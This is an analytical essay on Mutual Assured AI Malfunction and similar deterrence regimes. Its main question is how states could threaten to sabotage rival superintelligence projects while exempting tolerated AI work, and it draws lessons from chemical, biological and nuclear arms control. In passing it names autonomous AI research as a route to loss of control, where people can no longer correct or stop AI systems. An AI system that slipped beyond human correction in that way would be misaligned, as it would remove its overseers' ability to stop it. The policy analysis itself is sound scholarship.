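# Separating tolerated AI development from destabilizing projects under a deterrence regime

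## How a threat to disable rival AI projects would work

Superintelligence usually means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built it, and experts disagree about whether and when anyone will. Since 2025, a small literature in security studies has developed on what a powerful state would do if it believed a rival was close to building it. One answer is that the state would threaten to disable the rival's project, by sabotage or by force, and that the rival, expecting this, would hold back. A deterrence regime is a lasting situation in which states refrain from certain AI projects because rivals threaten to disable or punish them.

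A threat to disable rival AI projects cannot sensibly cover all AI. Businesses, hospitals and armies already use AI systems, and a state that expects an attack whatever it builds has no reason to hold back. The regime therefore needs a category of tolerated AI work, which rivals leave alone by stated agreement or settled practice. The boundary would depend on what states fear and how they would carry out the threat.

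### Models, chips and computing power

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by having computers process examples and adjust the numbers until the outputs become useful. Later rounds of improvement also count as training. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer or a piece of software. Training and inference both use specialised AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres.

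A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total that a developer spends on training measures the size of the training run. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. At its peak an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Suppose that 100,000 of them run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of that peak:

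100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

An observer who knows how many chips a rival has can estimate the largest training run the rival could complete in a given time, but cannot tell from that number alone whether the rival is using the chips for training.

### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. It might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They do not think promises would help much. In their example, Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use such a system only for peaceful purposes.

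That argument needs a large gap between the leader and everyone else, and the gap has been small. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, put China about six months behind the United States when it was written, and added that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply by pointing to intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If research ran at machine speed, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability. They also consider recursion the most worrying route to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, because human oversight would be thinnest when the systems were changing fastest. That would give allies as well as rivals cause for alarm.

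Critics dispute most of these steps. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that states can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an exotic attack on an arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and reach some fields long before others, and he thinks its discoveries will still need validation and manufacture before they confer power.

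Jacob Stokes takes a similar view of the payoff in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He makes no forecast. He stipulates that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how it could shift power between the United States and China, and he proposes five mechanisms:

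- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

None of them works automatically, because a state would have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Stokes expects that this could sometimes fail.

Stokes then follows the choices facing both governments through four phases. Both states pursue AGI, one comes close to achieving it, only one has it, and finally both do. A threat of sabotage matters most in the second phase, when there is still something to prevent. But Stokes warns that the phases may blur if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable, possibly leaving a government unsure which phase it is in. He also finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's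 AI community as it does Silicon Valley, which suggests that American planners would be wrong to assume an all-out Chinese race.

The danger remains because governments act on what they believe. Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. A leadership that wrongly expects to be subjugated may attack as readily as if it were right.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, sets out the best-known version of the idea. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The target is a "destabilizing project", which in practice means an AI project that a rival state considers threatening enough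 to justify disabling it, so the rival makes that judgement, not the developer.

A state first has to learn through espionage what its rivals are building, then let them know what it would not accept. If a rival goes ahead, the state can climb an escalation ladder from covert sabotage that degrades training, to open cyberattacks, to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down and lets the threatening state find out whether milder measures are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an early, limited act of sabotage can show a rival what the state will not accept when words have failed to.

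MAIM's proponents think the threat is workable because a frontier project, which tries to build an AI system more capable than any that exists, is physically vulnerable. Such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The proponents want to preserve much of this vulnerability. They advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation, and they favour data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also recommend talks about red lines, inspections (eventually with the help of AI), and a way to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable use.

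The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower had enough nuclear weapons safe from a first strike to destroy its attacker in return. Both rest on the idea that mutual vulnerability can restrain rivals. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and they argue that it can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Mazarr argues that peace held during the Cold War because neither side could gain from striking first, and that MAIM would reverse this logic by making striking first a standing policy.

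The shift from retaliation to prevention also makes it hard to decide which AI projects to tolerate. A government that waits for a missile launch has relatively little to interpret, but one that means to stop an AI project before completion must judge what the project is for while it is unfinished, usually from outside and with incomplete intelligence.

### Would the threat work?

David Abecassis doubts that states can find a line that is both visible and early enough. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, he argues that fully automated research is about as late a trigger as anyone could choose, and that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. He would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power in data centres, and accept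 that this would postpone some of AI's benefits. (The views are his own: MIRI published the essay in a series that does not speak for the whole institute.)

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can see chips and data centres, but that better algorithms, which are harder to see, may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built at comparatively low cost. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or it could see chips being stockpiled for a nationwide cloud service, mistake them for a bid for superintelligence, and attack.

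Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND objected that the threat is both hard to believe and dangerous to make. They published their critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the MAIM proposal. Mazarr later restated their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. They also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia.

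Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four: an unmistakable red line, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are uncertain about the other three, which concern whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and the risk of losing control of the weapons. They add that a state could deter the sabotage itself, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

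Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of these objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that recursion could outrun any response. They reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. Those projections concern something nobody has observed, and Abecassis relies on a different forecast. Their stronger argument is that many of the dangers, such as poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, would exist in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

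There is little evidence on whether sabotage can do more than delay a project. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which by his account probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. He also reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects and both kept advancing, but more slowly, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage need not be decisive, because even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less risky methods than recursion if those attracted less sabotage.

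Abecassis noticed a circularity in MAIM. Its proponents say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, but a state that cannot see whether a rival has crossed the line needs inspections before it can make the threat convincingly. To get around this, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states begin with the espionage and sabotage capabilities they already have and build up verification gradually. This is plausible if the early intelligence is good, but if it is poor, the first stage would be the most dangerous.

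Some proponents of such a threat argue that red lines need not be precise. They point out that no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody has said exactly how large an attack would bring what response. Such vagueness may well deter a government from the worst projects, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to know which of its data centres are safe.

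Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole chain. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China issues the threats, and gives:

- about 70 per cent to China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence
- about 60 per cent to China then acting forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months
- about 60 per cent to the United States then backing down rather than risking a world war

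The three probabilities multiply to about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, and the last two are not independent, since China is less likely to act if it expects fierce escalation. The result is still a fair indication of how unsettled the question is, since even an analyst sympathetic to the arguments thinks MAIM probably would not emerge.

### Where governments stand

No government is known to have adopted such a regime or published a list of AI work it would leave alone. The original MAIM proposal presented the regime partly as a description of the existing situation, but the public evidence for that is weak. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in such terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as the strength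 of the best model.

Diplomacy had not filled the gap by the middle of 2026 either. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, but such talks are far from an agreed boundary. Stokes recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and that it run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The second recommendation suggests that the United States has no settled public doctrine on such intervention.

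Some of MAIM's critics would prefer to have no such doctrine. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country's AI infrastructure resilient, with the aim of deterring conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr goes further, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress at all. Such a broad promise would remove the need to sort AI projects into tolerated and forbidden ones. Under any narrower policy, states must still decide which projects to threaten and which to leave alone, and the rival must understand the distinction well enough to act on it.

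## What it means to exempt an activity from a deterrent threat

A government may leave a rival's AI project alone without approving of it. It may never have found the project, or it may know about it and have no good way to stop it. In either case, the developer sees that nobody attacks. But a deterrence regime depends on what people expect to happen next, and some reasons to expect safety are much better than others.

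### Unnoticed, left alone or exempt

AI work counts as tolerated only if rival states know about it and still leave it alone. A secret training run doesn't qualify, since it is safe only while rivals don't know about it. If they discover it, the secrecy may count against it, because they will wonder why anyone would hide harmless work.

A developer has more reason to expect continued tolerance for work that rivals have known about and left alone for years. But the terms of that tolerance are not written down. A cloud company that has run 20,000 chips undisturbed cannot tell whether a rival would accept 200,000, because it does not know what the restraint depended on. The rival also never promised restraint, so it can change its mind without breaking a commitment.

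An exemption is a commitment by the threatening state not to act against a named activity or project while stated conditions hold. For example, a government might promise not to attack data centres that only run finished models for customers, if inspectors can visit them. Both sides need to know what the promise covers, how to tell whether the conditions hold, and how the exemption ends. The developer loses the protection if it breaks a condition, but if the state attacks while the conditions hold, everyone who relies on its other promises will see that it broke this one.

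Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, argued in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that commitments would be worthless if governments could undo them by declaration. He added that a government that abandons one commitment discredits others that it still wants people to believe. Schelling was writing about promises to fight for places such as Berlin, but the same reasoning applies to a promise not to attack.

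### Why compliance has to bring safety

Schelling's simplest example is a man with a gun who says, "One more step and I shoot." The threat is meant to give the listener a choice, so it deters only if he believes that standing still will keep him alive. Assurance is the part of a deterrent threat that promises no attack if the other side complies, and it can be unspoken. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling writes that the harm must appear to depend on the victim's behaviour, and that complying must be less bad for the victim than the harm.

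A threat can be worse than no threat if it comes without assurance that compliance will prevent the attack. Schelling, writing about surprise attack, noted that an enemy who expects to be hit regardless has more reason to do what the threat forbids, and to do it sooner. A government that expected sabotage of its data centres whatever it did would likewise have reason to hurry its frontier AI project and to hide it.

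Schelling also thought that strategists dwell on what they will do to an enemy who misbehaves and think too little about telling him what would satisfy them. There is some of the same imbalance in writing on AI deterrence. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, covering the red line, the threat and the target's willingness to weigh consequences. None concerns whether a state that complies will be safe. He closes by suggesting research on assurances, but these are about sharing AI's benefits.

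The omission is easy to overlook because ordinary deterrence provides assurance with almost no extra effort. A garrison on a border makes clear what it will resist, and each day without fighting confirms that staying back is safe. Schelling contrasted this with "compellence", his word for a threat meant to make someone act. Assurance is much harder to believe in that case, because someone who retreats a mile under threat needs to know that no demand for a second mile will follow.

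Schelling argued that making a rival stop an activity already under way has some of the character of compellence, and that the demand can be unclear when the activity is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. His example was subversion, but AI research also fits the description well. A state that agrees to give up fully automated research will ask whether its rival will demand an end to its large training runs next year.

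A state offered an exemption has grounds to ask whether its terms will later tighten. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that better transparency could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins, and they want the red lines to evolve through continuing talks. The target of the threat would see an earlier red line as a further demand, even if the threatening state considered it prudent. Some revision may still be unavoidable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, keeps changing as hardware and algorithms improve. A permanent exemption for all training runs below a fixed size would therefore protect more capable systems every year.

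### The target's calculation

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on assurance. Let q1 be the chance that the rival attacks if the target defies the threat, and q0 the chance that it attacks even though the target complies. D is the damage an attack would do, and G is what the target gains by defying. Defiance is worth G minus an expected loss of q1 × D. Compliance brings only an expected loss of q0 × D. The target does better to comply when

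(q1 − q0) × D > G

Suppose that D is 100, G is 30 and q1 is 0.5. These numbers, like all those that follow, are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If compliance brings near-safety, with q0 at 0.05, then

(0.5 − 0.05) × 100 = 45

which is more than 30, so the target complies. If the rival often attacks the wrong projects and q0 is 0.3, then

(0.5 − 0.3) × 100 = 20

and the target defies, although the threat against defiance is exactly as strong as before. With these values it switches from complying to defying when q0 passes 0.2.

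The threatening state might try to strengthen deterrence by attacking more readily. If that raises the chance of attack by 0.1 for compliant and defiant projects alike, the difference between the two chances stays the same, and the extra attacks add no incentive to comply. To increase that incentive, the state has to get better at telling compliant projects from defiant ones.

The RAND writers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued, in an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI development as by suffering a MAIM attack, because it loses its programme either way. In the same inequality, this amounts to setting D equal to G. The difference between q1 and q0 would then have to exceed 1, which is impossible for two probabilities, so no threat could work.

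The objection is sound if compliance means giving up advanced AI altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a determined rival away from the riskiest methods, but tolerating a wide range of AI development seems to answer the objection more directly. A state that can keep its civilian services and most of its research gives up only the additional gain from the forbidden project, and it could lose much more in an attack. Besides sparing bystanders, toleration therefore helps make compliance worthwhile.

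### The threatening state's calculation

The target cannot set q0 for itself, because that chance depends on how its rival reasons. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that a project is destabilizing, and s the chance that an attack would stop it. L is the loss that the rival would avert by stopping a truly destabilizing project, and C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack pays when

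p × s × L > C

With L at 1,000, s at 0.5 and C at 50, the rival attacks if p is above 50 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.1. If L is 10,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 0.01.

Suppose now that the developer accepts conditions, such as an inspection, that lower p to 0.05. At the lower stakes, the expected benefit of an attack is 25, half its cost, so the exemption holds. At the higher stakes, the expected benefit is 250, five times the cost, so the same conditions are not enough to preserve the exemption. A government that acted on this calculation would attack a project it thought 95 per cent likely to be harmless.

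This is awkward for MAIM, whose proponents hold that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, which makes L enormous. That belief helps make the threat credible, but it also makes any exemption hard to believe. A government that shared Mazarr's doubts about a decisive moment would estimate a much lower L and could tolerate more AI development, but it would also have less reason to threaten sabotage.

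Attacks on the lower rungs of an escalation ladder may hit more innocent projects than those on the upper rungs, though each attack does less harm. For example, an attacker might lose only 5 by using covert sabotage that succeeds one time in ten. With L at 1,000, the threshold for p is then 5 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.05, which is half the threshold for the more severe attack.

An exemption can change this calculation in two ways. Conditions that let the rival see more should lower its estimate of p for an honest project, and a public promise raises C, because breaking it would damage the attacker's reputation and perhaps lose it some allies. Neither effect is secure if the developer's government is hiding something elsewhere, because one secret project can raise suspicion of every site the government has declared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that considers firing missiles at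 a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system there. The state may make this mistake because the opponent has started to conceal its frontier work.

In the worst case, the rival's evidence about a compliant project looks the same as its evidence about a defiant one. Then q1 equals q0, the left side of the target's inequality is zero, and no amount of threatened damage will deter the target.

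### The circularity in demanding transparency

*Superintelligence Strategy* has a short passage on distinguishing destabilizing projects from acceptable use. It argues that states can reduce the risk of disabling data centres that only run consumer AI services if they coordinate and use the threat of attack as leverage to obtain inspections. The passage compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. It does not define acceptable use in general or propose a formal exemption.

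Abecassis calls this passage circular because the threat is supposed to win the inspections that it depends on. He sees one way out, which is for a state to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, including harmless AI projects and assets outside AI, until its rival allows inspections. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist such blackmail. He adds that any transparency gained by coercion would need the closest scrutiny before anyone trusted it. The method would also defeat the purpose of toleration, because a state would be threatening the same services that it later meant to exempt, and its rival would remember the threat when the state promised to spare them.

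Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and sabotage and add verification later. They say the first stage needs no agreement because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. States will not rush to build verification without a strong reason, but fear of sabotage gives them one. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

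The staged approach does break the circle for the threat, because a state can act against a flagrant project on its spies' reports, without inspectors. It does much less for an exemption, because justifying an exemption can take much better intelligence than justifying an attack. Suppose that espionage alone leads analysts to put p at 0.6 for a real bid for superintelligence and at 0.2 for an innocent data centre. They have told the two apart quite well, but if the threshold for attack is 0.1, the innocent data centre is still a target, and only the later stage's inspections could clear it.

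### A published list or deliberate ambiguity

A threatening state could publish a list of the AI work it exempts. The main advantage is that a company can tell whether its service is exempt before building it. Other governments can also see when the state breaks its promise to leave listed work alone, so the state has more to lose by breaking it.

A rival can also use a list of exempt activities to choose where to put a forbidden project. Abecassis observes that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model designed to be the best available programmer will probably also be better at AI research. An entry for "software development tools" could therefore exempt much of what the threatening state fears. Testing the model once and listing it by name would not be enough either, because developers can improve a finished model considerably with further training and additional software, in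 ways they do not fully foresee.

AI researchers have noticed the same difficulty with red lines in general. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that interview participants were divided over red lines for autonomous research. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the risk it stands for. Another, a former researcher at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A list of exemptions has both qualities, since a rival can follow it to the letter and still defeat its purpose, but everyone can check its terms.

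A rival might also encroach on the boundary step by step, which Schelling discussed as salami tactics. A child told to stay out of the water dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no step is much worse than the one before. Governments similarly probe a commitment in some small way that they can call an accident, and treat it as a precedent if nobody objects. An exempt data centre might add chips, begin adjusting models for its customers, and then lengthen the adjustment runs until they are hard to distinguish from training a new system. Abecassis expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow just as gradually, so that no single increase would seem to justify a response.

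If a rival accepts any expansion of up to 10 per cent over the previous level, ten expansions can multiply the original capacity by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, without a violation. Measuring each expansion against a fixed baseline is part of the remedy, because it puts a fixed ceiling on capacity. But technical progress makes that ceiling out of date, and somebody then has to decide again what the exemption covers.

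A deliberately ambiguous limit gives developers no clear line to build right up to. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this ambiguity by analogy with law, where words such as "reasonable" constrain people effectively without a precise definition. They describe tax law, which largely avoids such words, as particularly fragile. But they agree that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to shape expectations. Their analogy leaves out the courts. A citizen unsure what "reasonable" means can expect a judge to decide, usually before any punishment. Under a deterrence regime, the rival would interpret the standard, perhaps in secret, and the developer might learn of the decision only when its data centre was disabled.

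Ambiguity doesn't prevent encroachment either. Schelling thought that uncertainty about a commitment often invites small challenges, because a state that meets resistance can always say it misunderstood. He saw that uncertainty could also discourage challenges, since loopholes are less inviting when a country is known for sometimes reacting where it need not. He compared the effect to an occasional booby trap placed at random. This unpredictability is dangerous when applied to an exemption. If unpredictable attacks add 0.2 to both chances in the earlier example, q1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and q0 from 0.05 to 0.25. The target's reason to comply is no stronger, but its expected loss while complying rises from 5 to 25. It would have good reason to spend the difference on concealment and protection.

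Vague standards also leave more to the judgment of individual officials. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a worry from nuclear security that someone always fails to receive the message, and they argue that this kind of deterrence requires the main parties to share some basic beliefs about what would provoke an attack. A cyber unit with an exact list of protected sites is less likely to misread its orders than one with only a general sense of what its government will accept.

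A government could combine the two approaches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which discusses how to deter theft of American models and attacks on American AI infrastructure, recommends that the United States adopt a detailed, largely classified policy for its own officials and a deliberately less specific public statement. That division makes sense for deterring theft and attacks, because an attacker need not know exactly what the punishment will be. It would not work for exemptions, because an exemption can reassure a rival government only if that government, at least, knows what is safe. The rival could be told privately, but a private promise is easier to break.

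The threatening state would probably do better to define a protected core of activities exactly and stay vague about what surrounds it. The core would contain only work well short of anything the state fears, so a rival trying to exploit the exemption would first have to go through many activities that might not be exempt. Large civilian training runs would have no promise of safety, because even if their purpose is innocent, their equipment and methods look much like those of a frontier project.

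## How earlier arms control separated permitted from forbidden work

Governments dealt with dual-use technology, which serves both permitted and forbidden purposes, long before AI. Their treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons banned the weapons but allowed the industries and laboratories that could help make them. Unlike a treaty, which binds the state that does the work, an exemption from a deterrent threat binds the state that makes the threat. But both have to define what counts as harmless, and governments have been applying the treaties to hard cases for decades.

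### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, defines a weapon largely by what its owner intends. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are broad and include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

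The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, which a list of banned substances cannot do. Its lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that need particular checks, but a poison missing from them is still illegal as a weapon.

Inspectors cannot see intentions, so in practice they rely heavily on the clause about types and quantities. A laboratory that stores 50 tonnes of nerve agent has broken the rule even if it claims to study antidotes.

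The rules are tightest for Schedule 1, which contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that, according to guidance from the UK government (2016), have little other use. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total and may acquire no more than one tonne a year. It must make them at a single small-scale facility, with three exceptions:

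- one other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes
- other approved facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals
- laboratories may each make less than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, without declaring it

The 100-gram exception does not cover protective work, so a military laboratory that makes a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks must be one of the declared sites, while a medical laboratory making the same amount need not be. The rule is stricter for defensive research, presumably because such work is so close to preparing an attack.

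The annex also limits the size of reaction vessels at the single small-scale facility. Each may hold no more than 100 litres, and all those above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. Larger vessels would be easy for inspectors to notice. The state must also send the OPCW a detailed technical description at least 180 days before a new facility opens, then accept inspections and monitoring instruments on the site.

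Some chemical plants that make nothing on the schedules are also subject to inspection, because their equipment is versatile enough to be relevant. The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* note that, besides these routine visits, the treaty allows challenge inspections anywhere in a member state when other members suspect a violation.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, also draws its line by purpose. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty bans only types and quantities of germs and toxins that have no protective, preventive or other peaceful justification. It has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and no inspectors check the justification. A numerical limit would have been less useful anyway, since a laboratory can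 grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had no right to inspect the site, and the dispute over the cause continued until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

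The United States had the opposite difficulty in 2001, when it said its secret research was defensive and had no accepted way of proving it. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed projects that copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. The Times of London described three:

- a 50-litre vessel for growing germs, which scientists built in Nevada from hardware-store materials to see whether a terrorist group could do so undetected
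- a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, which the CIA built and tested
- a Pentagon plan to engineer a more potent anthrax bacterium and find out whether the military's vaccine still worked

The White House called the programme purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001), and it may well have been. But officials had argued privately about whether the projects were legal, and according to The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"*, many experts thought they violated the spirit of the treaty, if not its letter. The United States had also rejected a protocol that would have strengthened enforcement only weeks before the projects were disclosed. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that other governments said little about the disclosures, though a rival already considering sabotage might have reacted more strongly.

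States had also disagreed about who should decide what equipment was for. One party reserved the right to decide for itself. The United States objected, arguing that the treaty prohibited items whose design showed that they had no use other than the forbidden one, or that they were intended for it. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria. Even so, a model of a germ bomb is harder to defend under them than a 50-litre vessel.

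### Nuclear energy and India's peaceful explosion

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) gives civilian industry more freedom than either of the other treaties. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which in practice includes producing enriched uranium or plutonium that could also fuel a bomb. In return, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards (declarations, accounting, monitoring and inspections) that check whether anyone is diverting permitted material to weapons.

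The treaty is much stricter about explosions. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them or "other nuclear explosive devices", even for peaceful use. Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so Article V promised these states the benefits of any peaceful explosions, under international observation and without paying for the research, but they would never possess the device.

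India, which never joined the NPT, showed why the drafters wanted this rule. Canada had supplied it with a research reactor, CIRUS, which began operating in 1960. The agreement contained only minimal safeguards, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. The United States provided the heavy water the reactor needed. India had agreed in 1956 to use this water for peaceful atomic purposes, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable (Schneider 1974).

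Indian officials insisted that "any peaceful purposes" could include explosives. American officials replied that a peaceful explosion was "tantamount" to a weapons capability, and in 1970 the United States sent India a formal objection. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor's spent fuel, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

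India could claim to have kept its word because the agreements governed the purpose of the work but didn't define the device. But an explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so even if India's purpose was sincerely peaceful, Pakistan and China could learn very little from it about what India could now do. Better accounting for nuclear material might not have been enough either, since Schneider's cable quotes the Canadian nuclear regulator's opinion, from 1972, that enough material for a first device could easily disappear as "scrap or processing losses".

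### Why some technologies were easier to control

These treaties suggest that wording matters less than how much outsiders can see and how much a state is willing to show them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) turns this idea into a theory with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, rivals need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

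Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise as the technology becomes cheaper. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing can learn secrets about many others, so states are reluctant to let them in.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with varied means of checking | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
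| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that states check by intelligence or restricted inspections | Satellites after 1970 and cyber weapons: no arms control agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone" because checking compliance there requires the access that states will not give. Nuclear technology falls outside it because it is isolated, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could show Moscow they weren't building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. An AI exemption would need to provide the same kind of assurance.

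Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of facility, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

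Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also approach one to destroy it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Satellites had also become so useful to armies and businesses that inspections risked exposing far more than weapons.

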